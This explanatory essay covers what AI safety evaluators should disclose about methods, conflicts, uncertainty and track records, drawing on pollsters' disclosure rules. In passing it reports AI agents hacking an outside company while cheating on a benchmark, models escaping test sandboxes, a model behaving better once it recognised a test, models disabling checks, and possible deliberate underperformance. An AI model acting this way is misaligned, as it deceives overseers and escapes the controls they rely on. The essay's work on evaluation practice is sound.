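# What AI safety evaluators should disclose: track records, methods and timing

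## Who evaluates AI systems and what they could disclose

An AI evaluation tests an AI system or examines how the company behind it manages risk. Testers typically give the system questions or staged situations and analyse how it responds. Some tests measure a system's capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, while others look for troubling behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations examine a company's safety protocols rather than its models. Developers, the companies that build the systems, do much of this work in-house. In the sense that matters for trust, an evaluator is an outside person or body that carries out the test or review and reports a judgment.

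Most people who want to use that judgment cannot check it. They cannot run the unreleased model, read the training records or interview the staff, and many could not interpret the material if they had it. So they have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. One ground for that decision is a track record, a dated list of the evaluator's past assessments beside what people later found or what later happened. (An assessment is one evaluator's judgment on one system or practice at one date, together with the evidence behind it.) Another is a methods disclosure, an account of what the evaluator tested, how, with what access, and how the results led to the conclusion.

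### The evaluators

The best-known evaluators are small research organisations, many of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in California, has assessed whether new models could speed up AI research, and it investigates incidents where AI agents break into outside computer systems. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce is an AI research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

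Governments have their own institutes for evaluating AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as did Apollo Research, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will lead the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Ten such institutes belong to an international network that has published three joint testing exercises.

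Commercial firms have recently joined academics and civil society groups in evaluating AI systems. The consulting group Accenture entered the field in September 2026 through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The field is still small. Andrew Freedman told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems.

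### The people who rely on them

The developer is the first reader of most assessments. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing and fixing that ends in a decision on whether to release the model. The developer wants to know the exact conditions in which the model misbehaved so that its engineers can reproduce the failure. The developer can also check the evaluator's work because it has the model and the logs.

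*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, insurers, investors and policymakers among those who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist. Their needs differ. A regulator may want to know whether a company kept to its own safety policy. An insurer setting a premium probably has more use for the rate at which an evaluator's past verdicts proved wrong than for a description of its test questions. A business that buys a model wants to know whether the finding covers its intended use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that such businesses rarely have the developer's information they would need to run their own tests. It gives the example of a model that one firm uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants.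 Perhaps only the second use calls for an outside evaluation, and a finding about the first would be of little help in judging it.

More openness by developers would narrow this gap but not close it. In explaining why it uses outside evaluators, Anthropic says that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Brundage and colleagues, who are outside the company, reach a similar view and add that much of the material needs an expert to interpret it. If they are right, the public will still have to rely on evaluators, and on their credibility, however open developers become.

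### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company outside the test, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He pledged to give embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders working inside the company, ongoing access like that of an employee. They would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) during and after training. He cited the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's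 chief executive, called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who checks the same thing from outside, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers provides for publishing the evaluator's findings.

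These promises made an old problem more important. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, so anyone who doubts the commitment must now decide whether to believe the evaluators. Yet Kalkar and colleagues find that developers still largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what is published. By mid-October six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. In November OpenAI followed with a pilot for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that analyses models during training. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and its choice of partners but agreed that the access fell well short of the pledge.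 Publication terms vary by evaluator, and the first state laws on outside auditors and verification bodies mostly take effect later.

### One assessment from agreement to aftermath

METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, can serve as the example, with other cases where they make a point clearer.

When an evaluator agrees with a developer to assess a system, it could disclose its *conflicts of interest*. METR did the Opus 5.5 work unpaid, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but payment is not the only possible conflict. In another report, METR acknowledged that it had a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it worked with nonpublic models and used the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some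 people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

Accenture, by contrast, is paid directly by Anthropic for its evaluation work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group to sell Anthropic's products to enterprises. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern such evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Accenture does not seem to meet the second condition. Personal ties are harder to rule out. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise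 will probably have crossed paths with those they assess, and in such a small field a ban on every connection would leave few people able to do the work. Disclosing a connection at least lets readers take it into account.

The agreement also sets the *scope and access* of the evaluation, meaning which questions the evaluator may investigate, on which version of the model, with what tools and for how long. METR examined whether Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research and development, and it stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Without that statement, a hurried reader might take the research and development finding as reassurance about alignment. The time allowed is just as important to disclose, because readers learn much more from it than from the bare fact that a test took place. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for a pre-release test of its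 Astra model, that SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, and that it then received only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

It can also matter who ran the tests. In a joint exercise of the government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, annotated test data in Kiswahili, and received credit as a co-author. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that it ran a model. Across all three joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. The researchers consider an evaluator independent only if it can exercise its own judgment and report without undue influence, can carry out and repeat the tests, and can keep going over time. A list of participants on a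 title page would not show who ran the models or whether an evaluator meets these conditions.

Evaluators could also disclose their *methods*, including the tasks, the scoring, and the elicitation, which is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. These choices can entirely change what a result means. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that it recognised a test about 13% of the time, by saying so or by refusing to answer, and it generally behaved unusually well after recognising one. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. An evaluator that reports a reassuring figure for such a model should therefore also explain what it did to check whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

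The evaluator could disclose the *results and uncertainty* behind its judgment: the failures as well as the successes, the spread of scores, and how far the conclusion relies on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this reliance. At the lower levels, the evaluator depends on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, it can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible, which suggests that even a good assessment today should be labeled as giving fairly modest assurance.

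Many judgments also contain predictions, though evaluators seldom write them as such. An evaluator who concludes that a model is too weak to help a novice build a weapon is predicting that no novice will manage it with the model's help. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. That was a fair remark to make to a journalist, but nobody could score it without a probability, a date and a resolution rule, meaning a test fixed in advance that decides whether the claim proved true.

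METR disclosed that Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5, and that METR approved the final text. Readers usually learn less than this. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Often the only public record of an outside test is a passage in the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, with little detail on how the evaluators reached the result.

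The developer then decides whether to release the model, and the assessment is mostly forgotten. The evaluator could return to it months later and record the *later outcomes*: what users, attackers or other testers discovered, and whether the judgment held up. This takes care, because a judgment that was correct when made can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the system. They want evaluators to state the assumptions behind every finding and to treat the finding as expired when those assumptions fail. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version, use and setting, and have evaluators review it whenever the developer deploys an updated model. Without such limits in the original report, an evaluator can blame almost any wrong judgment on later changes to the model. If the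 evaluator itself made a mistake, such as a scoring error or a misread log, it could publish a *correction*, attached to the original so that people who relied on it are more likely to notice.

### Two separate choices

Most of these items belong either to an account of methods or to a track record. A track record shows whether an evaluator has been right, but not why. Someone who declared every early chatbot incapable of running a serious cyberattack unaided would have been right every time without conducting a single test, and nobody could have used that record to predict when the answer would change. A methods disclosure shows how an evaluator reached a judgment, but an evaluator can document its procedure perfectly and still mislead because, as Mallen also said, it is very hard to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

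An evaluator can publish either of them for everyone as a standing duty, or disclose it only to people who request it, usually under conditions and within a set time. Some arrangements fall in between. For example, Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

Disclosing methods and disclosing a track record are separate choices, though people tend to treat them as one, because the reasons for withholding each are different. Detailed methods can help a developer tune its model to the test, and in biology or hacking they may help someone do harm. A list of past verdicts and their outcomes is much less risky in these ways, though it may still reveal a developer's secrets. If an evaluator supplies that list only on request, it could show each person a flattering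 selection without their knowing what was missing. So an evaluator might sensibly publish its whole record and share its test questions only with those who have a good reason to see them.

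## What a full account of an evaluator's methods contains

An evaluator makes dozens of choices before reporting a score, and a mistake in any of them may not be visible in the score. A methods disclosure is useful to the extent that it helps readers find these mistakes, or at least see where to look. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives a minimum list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses it. The institute says evaluators should state the purpose of the test and the uses it covers, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Other guidance adds elicitation effort, access and time.

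### The question and the test

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100. That may be good enough for a business that wants to know how the model treats ordinary customers. It is much worse for someone worried about criminals, because a person who rephrases the request a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent. ISED therefore asks evaluators to say what kind of user they had in mind, and whether that user tries once or hundreds of times, so that readers can avoid applying the finding to situations the test didn't cover.

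The evaluator should also define what the test measures, because the name of a test is often broader than its content. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark called MATH to accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, which is one member of the MATH family. The gap can be more serious in safety work. A multiple-choice virology exam measures knowledge, but the evaluator may want to draw conclusions about practical help in a laboratory. *Best Practice*, the joint guidance on automated evaluations from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cautions that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily mark.

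The evaluator should say whether the test questions are public, when they were written, in what languages, and what kinds of task they contain. If the questions were on the internet before the developer trained the model, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. The date also matters because correct answers can change, as ISED points out with the question "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" The evaluator should also report how other models scored, because if they all score close to the maximum, the test can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

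Many evaluators now use a second AI model to grade the answers. If this judge misclassifies partial compliance as refusal, it will bias the score in one direction, and adding more questions won't help because the same error will recur. Readers can only suspect this if the evaluator names the judge model, its version and its instructions, and reports how many of its verdicts people checked and how often they disagreed with the judge.

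Faulty answer keys also distort results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. An agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident when the key was wrong. Removing tasks with known grading errors made almost every agent look better at predicting its own failures.

### The model and the effort to test it

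The same model can behave differently depending on its version, its standing instructions, how much randomness the evaluator allows in its answers, and how long it may reason before answering. The International Network notes that two hosting providers may also serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If the evaluator records these details, a buyer can notice if the tested configuration isn't the one on sale. For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should also say whether the developer's safeguards were on. If a model refuses every question about explosives, it gets a low score, but the reader learns almost nothing about how much it knows.

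An evaluator who tries to elicit a model's capabilities with only one prompt will probably underestimate the model, while one who keeps adjusting prompts to suit a fixed set of questions will end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The network's remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with a handful (two to five), tunes prompts and settings on most of the rest (typically 70–80%), and computes the reported result on the remaining 20–30%, which it hasn't looked at before.

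On a 200-question test, this leaves only 40 to 60 questions for the final score, which makes the result less precise. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can tune on a much smaller share. In either case, the evaluator should record what it tried, what it discarded and why. A reader can then judge whether it stopped because the model could do no better or because the budget ran out.

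The evaluator should also read the transcripts and report anything that undermines the score. Models sometimes look up answers online, disable a failing check or find a solution file left in the test environment. They may also recognise that they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The network advises evaluators to report any test awareness that a model expresses, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

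Readers need to know what access and how much time an evaluator had to judge how much weight to put on the sentence "we found no problem". *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to report whether they could only query the system or could also inspect its internals, and what documents, computing power, staff and time they had. A reader who remembers that SecureBio had four days with Astra won't assume that SecureBio checked for dangers it didn't mention.

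### From the score to the conclusion

ISED illustrates the uncertainty in a score with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of similar ones the evaluator might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. By the same calculation, a rival that scores 87 has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The intervals mostly overlap, so the rival's lead may be due to chance.

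Overlap is only a rough guide, though, and reporting the uncertainty of the difference between the scores is better. Suppose both models took the same 100 questions. The most favourable case for the rival is that it got right everything the first model got right, plus four more. If two equally good models differed on four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. That is well short of the usual standard of one in twenty, so even in this case the rival's 87 isn't enough to show that it is better. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the lead would be convincing, although the two intervals would still overlap slightly.

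A second source of uncertainty is that a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so the Princeton University researchers ran each task five times. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one fails the same tasks on every run while the other fails unpredictably. Engineers can work around the first agent's failures, but they couldn't tell from a single overall score which agent they had. The statistical technique also affects how precisely uncertainty is measured. NIST, the US standards agency, compared techniques on data from 22 models and three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, and found that generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) often measure uncertainty more precisely than current practice.

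A methods disclosure should cover conflicts of interest because they can produce errors that readers would never find in the technical pages. For example, a developer could commission five evaluators and publish only the mildest report, which might be flawless. Staufer and colleagues call this opinion shopping. They want reports to explain how the developer selected the evaluator, who paid, and what the contract and any non-disclosure agreement said.

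A full account also explains how the evaluator got from the score to the conclusion. The Princeton researchers give the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be suitable where a person checks its work but unsuitable where nobody does. An evaluator who calls 90% "safe" or "unsafe" should say which situation it assumed and what score would have changed its verdict. Setting that threshold before the test helps, because an evaluator who chooses it afterwards can unintentionally fit it to the result. Deciding the plan and objectives before collecting data is called preregistration in other fields, and the International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations too.

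### How the main reporting schemes compare

Four schemes now specify what evaluators should document, and they differ mostly in the kind of evaluation they cover. Staufer and colleagues derived the broadest, Audit Cards, from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. A card covers six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, what access and resources they have, the integrity of the process (selection, payment and contracts), and review and communication. Evaluators should give justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. The card can also include obsolescence criteria, which are changes to a system or its use that would make the finding out of date.

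Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have seldom filled in the forms earlier researchers designed for them. Their alternative, Evaluation Cards, uses software to gather published results and flag missing information, without assigning grades. One view shows researchers the exact settings, and another describes the gaps for policymakers in plain language, for instance that nobody documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

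NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft, AI 800-2, which the agency released for comment on 30 January 2026. The draft has parts on objectives, running the test, and analysis and reporting. According to a comment from Princeton University researchers, the reporting part recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers call transcripts a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents, because a final score doesn't show what an agent did to reach it.

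| Scheme | Applies to | Strongest on | Leaves aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Formal evaluations of any kind, in-house or external | Access, independence, expiry of findings | Detailed rules for each kind of test |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published benchmark results | Missing settings, comparison across sources | Decisions that leave no published trace |
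| AI 800-2, by NIST (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Statistics, sharing of data, qualified claims | Other types of evaluation |
| Best Practice, by the International Network | Automated tests that use existing questions | Elicitation, settings, logs | Attacks on safeguards, studies of human uplift, interpretation of results |

The NIST draft and the network's guidance overlap a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be. The network wrote its guidance to complement the draft, and NIST (2026) says the preliminary consensus at the network's December 2025 meeting reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft.

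That advice also fits some evaluations much better than others. Someone asking whether a model could help a novice make a weapon would want a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. The network leaves these studies out of scope. NIST opened a separate draft on them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November. For now, an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would probably do best to follow the network on elicitation and Audit Cards on nearly everything else.

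### What existing reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues used their card to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They gave each report 0 (no coverage), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine components. They scored disclosure rather than quality, so a report with no review process could still earn full marks on that component by disclosing this and explaining why.

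The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources. Only 3 mentioned selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those passages were mostly about the people hired for human comparison groups. None stated when its findings would become obsolete.

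Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research or the government institutes). They average nearly 1.0, against about 0.8 for the developers' own reports, but all seven score zero on integrity, the component on which an outsider's credibility most depends. The sample is small and ends in February 2025, and practice has improved in places since then. METR, for example, later published a statement about its free computing power and its staff's friendships, which is the kind of disclosure the seven reports lacked.

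Reuel and colleagues looked at far more material in much less depth. Their software covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result included the minimum information needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness setting and the maximum length of an answer. At least one item was missing in 96.5% of cases. Every result from tests of agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers supplied none.

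Some of the results in the collection come from public leaderboards, which may omit settings that the evaluator recorded. Such omissions are still bad for anyone who relies on the leaderboard, but they are weaker evidence about the evaluator's own reporting. In 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same thing, just over half diverged by more than 5%. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variation, and the example of 83 and 87 shows how easily a gap of about that size can arise by chance on a short test. The firmest finding may be that 98.2% of all the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In nearly every case, readers have nothing to compare the result with and need the methods all the more.

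### Withholding part of the method

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details from the public. ISED gives three, and in each case the evaluator can disclose something useful instead.

Some test questions are too dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model knows how to make a weapon, an evaluator may need questions paired with correct answers, which would together serve as instructions for making one. The evaluator can instead explain who wrote the questions, how experts validated them and what topics they cover, and can add harmless invented examples. For instance, the firm Scale AI keeps the data private for DualChem, a chemistry test it made with NIST's AI centre. But FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, that experts curated them and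 PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and that the best models were about 67% accurate. If all 600 questions counted towards the 67%, a reader can calculate that it has a margin of error of roughly four points either way.

The second reason is that a full account of how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards would let anyone repeat the attack. The evaluator can still describe the setup in general terms, as long as nobody could work out the prompts from the description. By the same logic, it could usually also report how many attempts it made, how many succeeded and how skilled the attackers were. It can share the techniques themselves with the developer or a government institute.

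The last is contamination. Developers may train later models on whatever an evaluator publishes, on purpose or by accident. ISED suggests that evaluators publish part of the test and keep the rest private. If a model scores 90% on the public part and 70% on an equally difficult private part, it was probably trained on the public questions. The evaluator can publish both scores along with representative questions. ISED thinks the private share has to be large, because a developer can generate endless practice material from a few released questions. Some testers publish nothing in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models only on data they can't have been trained on.

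None of this is free for the reader. Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench because they could examine its tasks, and with a secret test only the evaluator, or someone it admits, can find them. The evaluator should therefore say what it has withheld and on which of the three grounds. It is also worth noticing how little the grounds cover. They can justify hiding questions and prompts. They give no reason to hide the number of questions, the judge's error rate, the days of access or the source of the evaluator's income. (Developers have further reasons of their own for demanding redactions.)

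### Declaring the assumptions behind a conclusion

An evaluator could disclose everything described so far and still leave the reader unsure why the results justify the conclusion. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that a clean test result shows a model to be safe only if certain assumptions are true. The evaluator must have thought of the relevant threats, the test tasks must be valid stand-ins for the real ones, and elicitation must have been adequate. If any of these assumptions is false, a dangerous model can produce a clean result. Assumptions that aren't written down don't get reviewed, so the paper proposes that regulators who rely on evaluations require a list of the assumptions with a justification for each. Barnett and Thiergart think that many can't be justified well at present, and that development should stop when the justification is inadequate,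 just as it should when a test reveals unacceptable danger.

They place this duty on developers, but the argument applies at least as well to an outside evaluator who signs the conclusion. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon after giving it a series of laboratory planning tasks 100 times and seeing it fail every time.

The conclusion assumes that the evaluator considered how a novice might use the model. A novice might need only patient help with a step that keeps failing, rather than a complete plan. If the tasks covered only planning, we can learn little from the results about whether the model can give that help.

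Treating a failed test as evidence of safety assumes that a model with the dangerous ability would have passed. A hard, realistic test is good for showing that a capability is present, because success is difficult to explain away. Showing that it is absent requires tasks so basic that no model could be dangerous without managing them. People often overlook that failure on a very hard task is weak evidence of safety, since causing harm in practice may be easier. The evaluator should therefore explain why each task used to show absence is a necessary step, not just a relevant one.

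The next assumption is that no determined user would get much more out of the model than the evaluator did. The evaluator can support this assumption with a record of the prompts it tried and results from tests with safeguards off. But a user might retrain the model or connect it to better tools, and the model might have deliberately underperformed in testing. If the evaluator had access only through the ordinary interface, it probably can't rule out deliberate underperformance, and should say so.

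A model that fails 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this matters depends on whether a novice could recognise the one good answer among the bad ones, which is another assumption. The argument also holds only for the tested version, so the evaluator has to say which updates or new tools would invalidate it.

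If the evaluator is 90% confident in each of four such assumptions, and they are independent, it should be only about 66% confident that all of them hold. If one fails, the conclusion might still be true, but the tests wouldn't be the reason to believe it. It will often be more honest to claim less, for example that a named version, with safeguards off and after two weeks of prompting by three specialists, failed 100 attempts at tasks the evaluator believes a novice would need help with.

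Listing an evaluation's assumptions is a lot of work. Staufer and colleagues concede that even their checklist may burden small organisations on tight deadlines, and a list of assumptions has no natural end. Evaluators could also resort to boilerplate, as companies do when they warn investors of every conceivable risk. Evaluators can partly address both problems by declaring only the assumptions whose failure would reverse the conclusion, and by wording them so that somebody could prove them wrong. For example, "Elicitation may have been incomplete" fits any result, but another evaluator with access to the model could test the claim that "Retraining the model on public biology papers would not let it pass these tasks".

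## Publishing methods to everyone or supplying them on request

An evaluator that has written a full account of its methods still has to decide who may read it. If it supplies part of the account only on request, whether anyone receives that part depends on the rules: who may ask, what they may ask for, what conditions and deadlines apply, who hears appeals, and whether anyone records refusals. Opinion pollsters have worked under such rules for years, and their experience shows how each rule can fail.

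### How pollsters answer requests

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its ethics code in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires pollsters to disclose twelve items to readers as soon as they release results. These include the sponsor, the exact wording of the questions, how the pollster recruited the sample, the dates and the weighting. Another of the twelve, which the 2021 version did not include, is any use of AI in collecting or processing the data. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) lists the same twelve items for members of its Transparency Initiative, who promise to publish them with every public poll.

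AAPOR gives pollsters 30 days from any request to supply seven further items. These include how the firm manages its panel of respondents, how it trained its interviewers, and enough detail to repeat any statistical modelling. AAPOR also expects pollsters to share the dataset on request, stripped of anything that identifies respondents, though they may hold it back for up to a year.

Readers need the twelve items, roughly, to interpret a poll and the others to check it. An AI evaluator could divide its material in the same way. It would publish the model version, the days of access and the number of questions with the result, and make the graders' instructions, scoring code and list of discarded runs available to anyone who wanted to check it.

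Under AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, any member of the public may ask for a pollster's methods. A narrower rule is easier to follow but exposes fewer mistakes. In 2010 Nate Silver, who rated pollsters on their past accuracy, declined to publish his database but let each pollster verify its own entries. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *Are Nate Silver's Pollster Ratings "Done Right"* (2010) reports that Monmouth asked for its entries and found that six of the 17 polls listed were another pollster's work, one poll was missing, and two election results were wrong. Silver promised to correct the errors. But nobody outside could check the whole database, and a pollster had little reason to report errors that flattered it.

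People can only request what they know exists, so an evaluator that withholds material has to list it. They also need to know whom to ask. When a pollster's client publishes the results, AAPOR puts the duty to disclose on the client, and it suggests contract wording that leaves the pollster free to answer as well. Uncertainty about whom to ask can also arise when a developer quotes an evaluator's finding in a system card. Unless the two have agreed who will answer questions, each can send the reader to the other.

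AAPOR lets pollsters describe proprietary methods in general terms. In its example, a pollster says it weighted results by likelihood of voting, using a proprietary formula based on several questions. Readers can't tell from that description whether the formula moved the result by half a point or by six. The pollster could show this without revealing the formula by publishing the result with and without it. An evaluator with a secret elicitation technique could do the same.

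A thirty-day deadline for answering requests is fast by academic standards, but if a pollster publishes ten days before an election, even someone who asks at once may wait until almost three weeks after the vote. An evaluator whose report accompanies a model's release would need a much shorter deadline for anything that could change a buyer's mind. The deadline should also apply to a complete answer, because otherwise a partial reply on the last day would meet it.

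### Appeals and refusals

The case of Strategic Vision, a polling firm, shows that a firm can keep refusing requests for its methods until an inquiry is over. After pollsters misjudged the 2008 New Hampshire primary, AAPOR set up a committee to find out why. HuffPost reported that when the committee published its findings more than a year later, 3 of the 21 firms involved had still not provided even the minimum disclosure. AAPOR then brought a complaint under its code against Strategic Vision. According to Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*, the firm's partial reply left out response rates, weighting and estimating procedures. Its chief executive said that AAPOR was asking for trade secrets.

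AAPOR publicly declared the firm in violation. AAPOR's standards chair, Stephen Blumberg, stressed in the announcement that the investigation had not addressed the accuracy of the polls. AAPOR could not expel the firm because it was not a member, and about six months later the firm was publishing polls again (Research Live, 2010).

The other well-known case was about science rather than elections. Gilbert Burnham, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, led a study published in October 2006 that put the number of Iraqis who had died as a result of the US-led invasion at 650,000. After a complaint from one of its members and an eight-month inquiry, AAPOR censured him for refusing to disclose what it called basic facts about the research, according to History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths*. The censure came in early 2009, more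 than two years after the estimate made headlines. The Los Angeles Times (2009) observed that AAPOR objected to his refusal to answer but did not flatly reject his findings.

This narrowness is a strength, because an appeals body can decide whether someone withheld information without first settling whether the result was right, which might be impossible in AI evaluation. But the body could only embarrass people, and it took a very long time to do so. An appeals body for AI evaluators would have more force if evaluators agreed beforehand to accept its rulings, or if buyers and regulators stopped relying on evaluators who lost their cases.

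AAPOR also keeps most complaints secret. Blumberg told HuffPost (2009) that AAPOR could not reveal whether anyone had filed a complaint or what action followed, unless the case ended in public censure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an uncensured pollster answered every request, never received one, or refused one and settled the matter privately.

Evaluators can remedy this with a public log that gives the date of each request, what the person wanted, the outcome and the ground for any refusal. They can leave out the requester's name. Kalkar and colleagues want verification organisations to keep a similar record of their requests to developers, with the reason, the timing and the effect on the assessment. Two recent agreements also let evaluators report a refusal without revealing the withheld information. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic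 grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something OpenAI staff told it. It would be odd for evaluators to insist on the right to report developers' refusals while keeping their own from readers.

### How often a request succeeds

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) tested whether researchers who say their data are available on request supply them when asked. They looked at articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019 and found 1,792 whose authors had indicated that they would share their data. They wrote to all of these authors. Of those asked, 254 replied and 123 (just under 7%) supplied data.

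Requests for data are more likely to fail the later they are made. For *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, Vines and colleagues (2014) requested the data behind 516 biology articles that were 2 to 22 years old. Among authors who reported what had become of their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% with each year of the article's age. At that rate, the odds fall to about a sixth of their initial level after ten years.

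AI evaluators may do worse on this count, because some of their evidence belongs to the developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest controlled environments that restrict how much of a developer's information an evaluator can copy or keep. This protection is sensible, but a request could arrive when the evaluator no longer has the evidence. The evaluator could avoid this by assembling the full package when it publishes the report and leaving it with a third party that can store it securely, such as a government institute.

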